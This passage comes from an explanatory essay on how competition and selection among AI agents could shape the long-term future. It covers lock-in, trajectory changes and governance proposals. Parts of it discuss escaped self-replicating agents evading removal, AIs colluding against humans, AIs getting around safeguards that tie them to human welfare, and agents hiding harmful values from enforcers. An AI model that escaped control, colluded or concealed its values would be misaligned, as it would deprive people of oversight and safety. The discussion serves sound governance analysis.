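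The winner could secure its rule in stages. MacAskill suggests that leaders who were confident of staying in power for ten years could use that time to make the next 20 secure, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For their rule to last, the risk of losing power would also have to fall from one period to the next. If it stayed at 10% per period, the leaders would have only a 12% chance of lasting 20 periods, or about 10 million years. If it started at 10% and halved each period, their chance of staying in power would never fall below 81%.

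MacAskill uses "persistent path-dependence" to cover more than permanent regimes. The term refers to effects that could easily not have happened, that can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence, and that change how good we should expect the far future to be. For example, whether the US or China becomes dominant could matter even if that country later changes greatly. Based on his own judgement rather than a calculation, he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

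An early winner might owe its position mainly to luck and a few months' head start, since selection would have had little time to change anyone's values. After a long contest, the winner would be more likely to have values that had helped it compete, so lock-in would stop selection but preserve its results. Assadi points out that people could then regain the ability to choose the future, but competition would already have changed what they would choose.

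Finnveden and colleagues give a more general reason to expect lock-in eventually. If the world has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability of having entered one is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99.99% after 10,000.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to any order with a fixed chance of collapse. If that chance were 0.01% a year, an order would last 10,000 years on average, followed by about 1,000 years of competition before the next one. The world would spend about 91% of its time locked in, but each period of competition could change which values came next.

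The orders that lasted longest would take up most of history. If half of all new orders lasted 100 years on average and the other half lasted 100,000, the longer-lasting half would account for 99.9% of the time the world spent locked in. This would be natural selection in Lewontin's sense only if new orders inherited traits from earlier ones. Even without inheritance, it would favour whatever made an order last, which might not be anything people value. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could become more stable by stagnating, because officials would find it easier to avoid all change than to work out which changes threatened the regime.

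## What does this imply for efforts to shape the long-term future?

People who try to improve the far future must assume that some of what they do now will still matter then. Competition among AI agents could erase the differences they make. The value of trying therefore depends on how fast that would happen, and on whether anyone can restrain competition without doing something worse.

### Trajectory changes

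In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead describes the world's trajectory as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness, culture and the overall state of the world over time. He distinguishes three kinds of benefit. If a doctor cures a child's blindness, the "proximate" benefit is that the child can see. The cure may also speed up development, because the child may grow up to do work that moves the economy along its path slightly faster. The third kind of benefit comes from a trajectory change, which alters the path itself.

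Thomas Edison's light bulb mostly sped up development, since someone else would have invented one later. The US Constitution changed the trajectory of development, because its framers could easily have written a different document and it is now hard to amend. Beckstead counts preventing human extinction as an extreme trajectory change. *Past and future trajectory changes* uses "trajectory change" more narrowly, for changes that improve the long-term future in some way other than preventing an existential catastrophe. The effects of these changes must also be extremely long-lasting, morally significant and not inevitable.

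MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) offer a similar test in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. Significance is the average value that a feature of the world adds per unit of time, and persistence is how long the feature lasts. Contingency is how much of that value would not have existed without the action being assessed. Multiplying the three gives the value of the action.

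For example, suppose a treaty against torturing conscious AIs adds one unit of value a year for 10,000 years. If nobody else would ever have agreed to it, its negotiators deserve credit for 10,000 units. If others would have signed the same treaty 50 years later, the contingency is only 0.5%, and the negotiators deserve credit for 50 units.

### How fast competition erases a difference

Selection affects this calculation mainly by changing how long a difference lasts. If competition has a 1% chance of erasing a difference in each century, the difference lasts 10,000 years on average, compared with 200 years if the chance is 50%.

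| Chance of erasure per century | Average duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 99% | 90% |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 10% | 1,000 years | 35% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 200 years | 0.1% | almost 0% |

Selection also affects contingency, or whether an outcome would have happened without a particular effort. Competition would probably make AI agents cheaper even if nobody campaigned for it. A campaign to give agents time for play might achieve something nobody else would have done, but the change won't last if play is a competitive handicap. Deliberate efforts therefore have the best chance of making a lasting difference where the alternatives are about equally competitive.

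Competition can even preserve an early difference. Once most people in a country drive on the left, anyone who switches to the right does worse, even though the right would work just as well if everyone used it. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord says that if society has several long-term equilibria, early actions may determine which one it reaches. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of humans and AIs, runs that began in the same state ended differently because of early chance events, which suggests how this could happen.

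Nobody knows how quickly competition would erase the effects of work to shape the long-term future, and this uncertainty is a reason to try. If there is a 90% chance that the risk of erasure is 50% a century and a 10% chance that it is 1%, the effects would last an average of 1,180 years, of which the less likely case contributes 1,000. So people who think competition will probably erase their work soon may still have good reason to do it.

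The same reasoning leads to uncomfortable conclusions when the probabilities are tiny. A one-in-a-million chance of lasting a trillion years adds a million years to the expected duration and outweighs everything else. Beckstead spends two chapters on tiny chances of enormous value and concludes that he has no solution.

### Three views of the present

**The effects of present efforts will fade.** Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects the general form of this view, which it calls "persistence skepticism". If only extinction had lasting effects, altruists who cared about the far future would try to prevent it and do little else. They would have no long-term reason to work on AI alignment, since an AI that killed everyone would still continue the civilisation humans had started. Immediate benefits would also matter more. Beckstead gives less priority to reducing suffering on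 factory farms than he otherwise would, because he expects it to have little effect on the far future. That reason would disappear if the alternatives had no lasting effect either.

Few writers defend the evolutionary version outright. Hanson's models of space settlement come close to it, but he thinks coordination during a crucial period could change the outcome. Assadi argues that if people fear an evolutionary future because they think decision-makers have little control over history, they should also doubt that good decisions will prevent it.

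**The present is unusually important because it may settle whether evolutionary selection determines the long-term future.** Hendrycks, Bostrom, and Müller and colleagues all hold some version of this view. Hendrycks thinks humans can thwart natural selection now that they understand it, but will probably fail by default. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers lock-in at least as likely as extinction this century. MacAskill likewise thinks civilisation can still be changed but may soon become hard to change.

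This view requires competition to be powerful if left alone but weak enough for people to restrain. Assadi measures tractability by how much the chance of value erosion would fall if people made the best effort they reasonably could to prevent it, compared with making no effort. If that effort reduced the chance from 30% to 29%, the danger would be large, but people could do little to reduce it.

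**Selection is too weak to override ordinary choices.** Boudry and Friederich write about AI rather than the far future, but they see AI as domesticated, which implies that this holds for as long as humans control its reproduction. Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that good values could keep their share of influence if the agents holding them competed as well as their rivals. *Beyond Existential Risk* also expresses doubt that evolutionary forces could make a single kind of society inevitable, because future people will probably understand those forces and be able to coordinate against them.

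This third view fits 2026 best, since people still do almost all the copying of AI systems. But it could stop being true over the next century. In that case, people alive now would have an opportunity that their successors will lack, as the second view claims.

### A dystopia that nobody wants

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could happen through extinction, through a collapse of civilisation from which it never recovered, or through a dystopia that nobody could escape. He divides such dystopias by who wants them:

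- In an **undesired** dystopia, people don't want the world they live in, but its structure makes it almost impossible for them to change it together.
- In an **enforced** dystopia, a small group wants that world and imposes it on everyone else.
- In a **desired** dystopia, most people want that world because they are mistaken about what is good.

Evolutionary outcomes belong under the first heading, which Assadi says Ord discusses only briefly. *Beyond Existential Risk* also counts them as existential catastrophes if evolution permanently erodes everything of value. A smaller loss would be a bad trajectory change but not an existential catastrophe.

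Selection can change what people and AIs want, so an undesired dystopia may not stay undesired. If minds that enjoyed nothing but work replaced all the others, the survivors might be content. Beckstead points out that people today can usually leave a problem for later generations to fix, but not if those generations no longer see it as a problem. Attempts to stop competition could also produce one of Ord's other dystopias. A world government might become a tyranny or preserve mistaken values that most of its citizens shared.

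### Controlling reproduction

Müller and colleagues want humans to keep central control of AI reproduction. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that this control "needs to be absolute and complete", because anything less would select for agents that escape it.

Imperfect control could still help a lot. If each escaped agent leaves an average of 0.9 successors before someone removes it, an outbreak dies out after about ten agents. If it leaves 0.5, the outbreak dies out after about two. Suppose one agent in 1,000 acquires a trait that lets it evade removal. Such an agent would then appear in about 1% of outbreaks with 0.9 successors per agent, and in about 0.2% with 0.5. Better control makes evasion five times less likely in this example but doesn't rule it out, so the biologists are right that one successful evasion could matter more than many failed ones.

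Complete control over copying would be very hard, since anyone with suitable hardware can already copy published models. A government that wanted to prevent every unauthorised copy would have to monitor computers worldwide. It would also decide who could have AI workers, soldiers and police, which is a dangerous amount of power to give any institution. A narrower rule against releasing agents that can replicate themselves, which Boudry also supports, would need less surveillance but would be easier to evade.

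### Motives, consciences and an AI Leviathan

Hendrycks prefers to combine several imperfect safeguards, so that one may stop what another misses.

Hendrycks's first proposal is to give AIs better objectives. But rewards can backfire. In his story of a dog in Paris in 1908, people gave the dog a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and it eventually began pushing children into the river so that it could rescue them. Even a well-chosen objective might lock in the moral mistakes of its time. If advanced AI had arrived in the 1960s, Hendrycks says, its objectives would have reflected that decade's prejudices.

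He therefore suggests a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for different moral theories, with each theory getting delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. Utilitarian delegates who wanted to replace humans and Kantian delegates who only opposed killing them could agree to let humans live and make them as happy as possible. This protects people better than either theory alone, but someone still has to choose the theories and their shares of the votes.

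An artificial conscience is a separate module that blocks an agent's immoral actions, whether or not anyone is watching. But it would block some profitable actions too, so companies might remove it unless inspectors kept restoring it.

Hendrycks also proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and humans that restrains any AI trying to dominate the rest. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans banded together against would-be tyrants and that weapons helped the weak resist the strong. The coalition would work only if no agent were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be much harder to assemble against an agent close to that threshold. To match an agent with 30% of all power, the coalition would need 43% of the remaining power, compared with 82% for an agent with 45%.

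The coalition's AI members could also collude against humans. Hendrycks suggests making AIs depend on human welfare to function, but he expects evolutionary pressure to eventually produce AIs that get around this. The measure might still give people time, which would help if they used it to build a more durable safeguard.

He also advises against giving AIs rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's power to remove harmful agents. He advises against building AIs that can suffer, too. If companies built them anyway, withholding rights would leave those AIs unprotected. The lack of protection could last, since *Beyond Existential Risk* includes the legal rights of digital beings among the decisions that society could lock in.

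### Agreements to limit competition

Safeguards that slow a company down are easier to keep if its rivals adopt them too. Assadi describes a proposal for environmental treaties in which each country deposits a large sum that it loses if caught cheating, and suggests that other kinds of treaty could do the same. If a country deposited $100 billion and had a 30% chance of being caught, cheating would cost it $30 billion on average. This would deter a violation worth $20 billion, but probably not one that offered lasting military supremacy.

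Actual cooperation in 2026 was much looser. In September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and external auditing (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). That month, the US also announced a continuing dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*).

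Both could help people notice dangerous agents sooner, and rivals who talk regularly may find it easier to agree on stricter limits. But voluntary agreements get weaker as competition increases, because a company that loses business by keeping its promises can stop keeping them. Hendrycks observes that aviation rules "are written in blood", because regulators often learned from crashes, and he argues that AI rules have to come before a disaster.

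### Tyranny or competition

A body powerful enough to stop selection everywhere could also do many other things. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. This government would also make the future 5% worse at all later times by reducing cultural and moral diversity and locking in more authoritarian control. If survival without this government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it.

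The result changes if the government would also prevent an evolutionary catastrophe. Suppose unrestrained competition has a 20% chance of destroying everything of value. The expected value without the government then falls to about 79 (0.99 × 0.8 × 100), so the government is the better choice unless it has more than about a 17% chance of becoming an equally worthless tyranny. Nobody can estimate either risk well, and a cruel tyranny could be worse than worthless. But the example shows why the dangers of a world government have to be weighed against the risks of leaving competition alone.

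Carlsmith takes both dangers seriously. He compares people who suppress every potential rival to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He also warns that supporters of central control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, when they might instead get stagnation, incompetence or totalitarian rule. Still, he thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, at least from agents with locust-like values.

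Those limits could be fairly narrow. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every kind of value except locust-like ones, and he agreed that this would help if only a few kinds of value had an unfair advantage. Enforcing one prohibition would take less power than managing the whole economy. But the enforcers would have to recognise locust-like values in agents that had strong reasons to hide them, and the enforcers might be tempted to call ordinary opponents locust-like.

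### Dispersed power

*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends distributing power in the institutions that will govern advanced AI, so that no country or company predominates. This makes tyranny less likely and keeps the future from depending on a single set of values. If several groups divide up the resources of space, a group with good values can do some good even if the others do none, and increasing its share from 10% to 11% would be a lasting improvement. But dispersed power also allows competition to continue. The division would last only if each group could defend its territory, or if all of them enforced common limits on things like copying and expansion.

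Assadi thinks promoting cooperation between independent powers may be more promising than promoting a world government. If the powers agreed to common limits but stayed independent, the others could notice when one went wrong and, if necessary, resist it. But each would also be free to refuse, so a state that expected to win the competition might never join.

*Beyond Existential Risk* also suggests delaying irreversible decisions, for example through a temporary ban on claiming territory in space, and adding clauses to major treaties so that they lapse unless governments reauthorise them. Such clauses would make mistaken rules easier to end, but good rules could lapse too. If a treaty on copying AI agents came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 90% chance of passing each time, it would have only a 59% chance of passing all five renewals in its first century. States that had gained most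 from competition in the meantime would have the strongest reason to vote against it.
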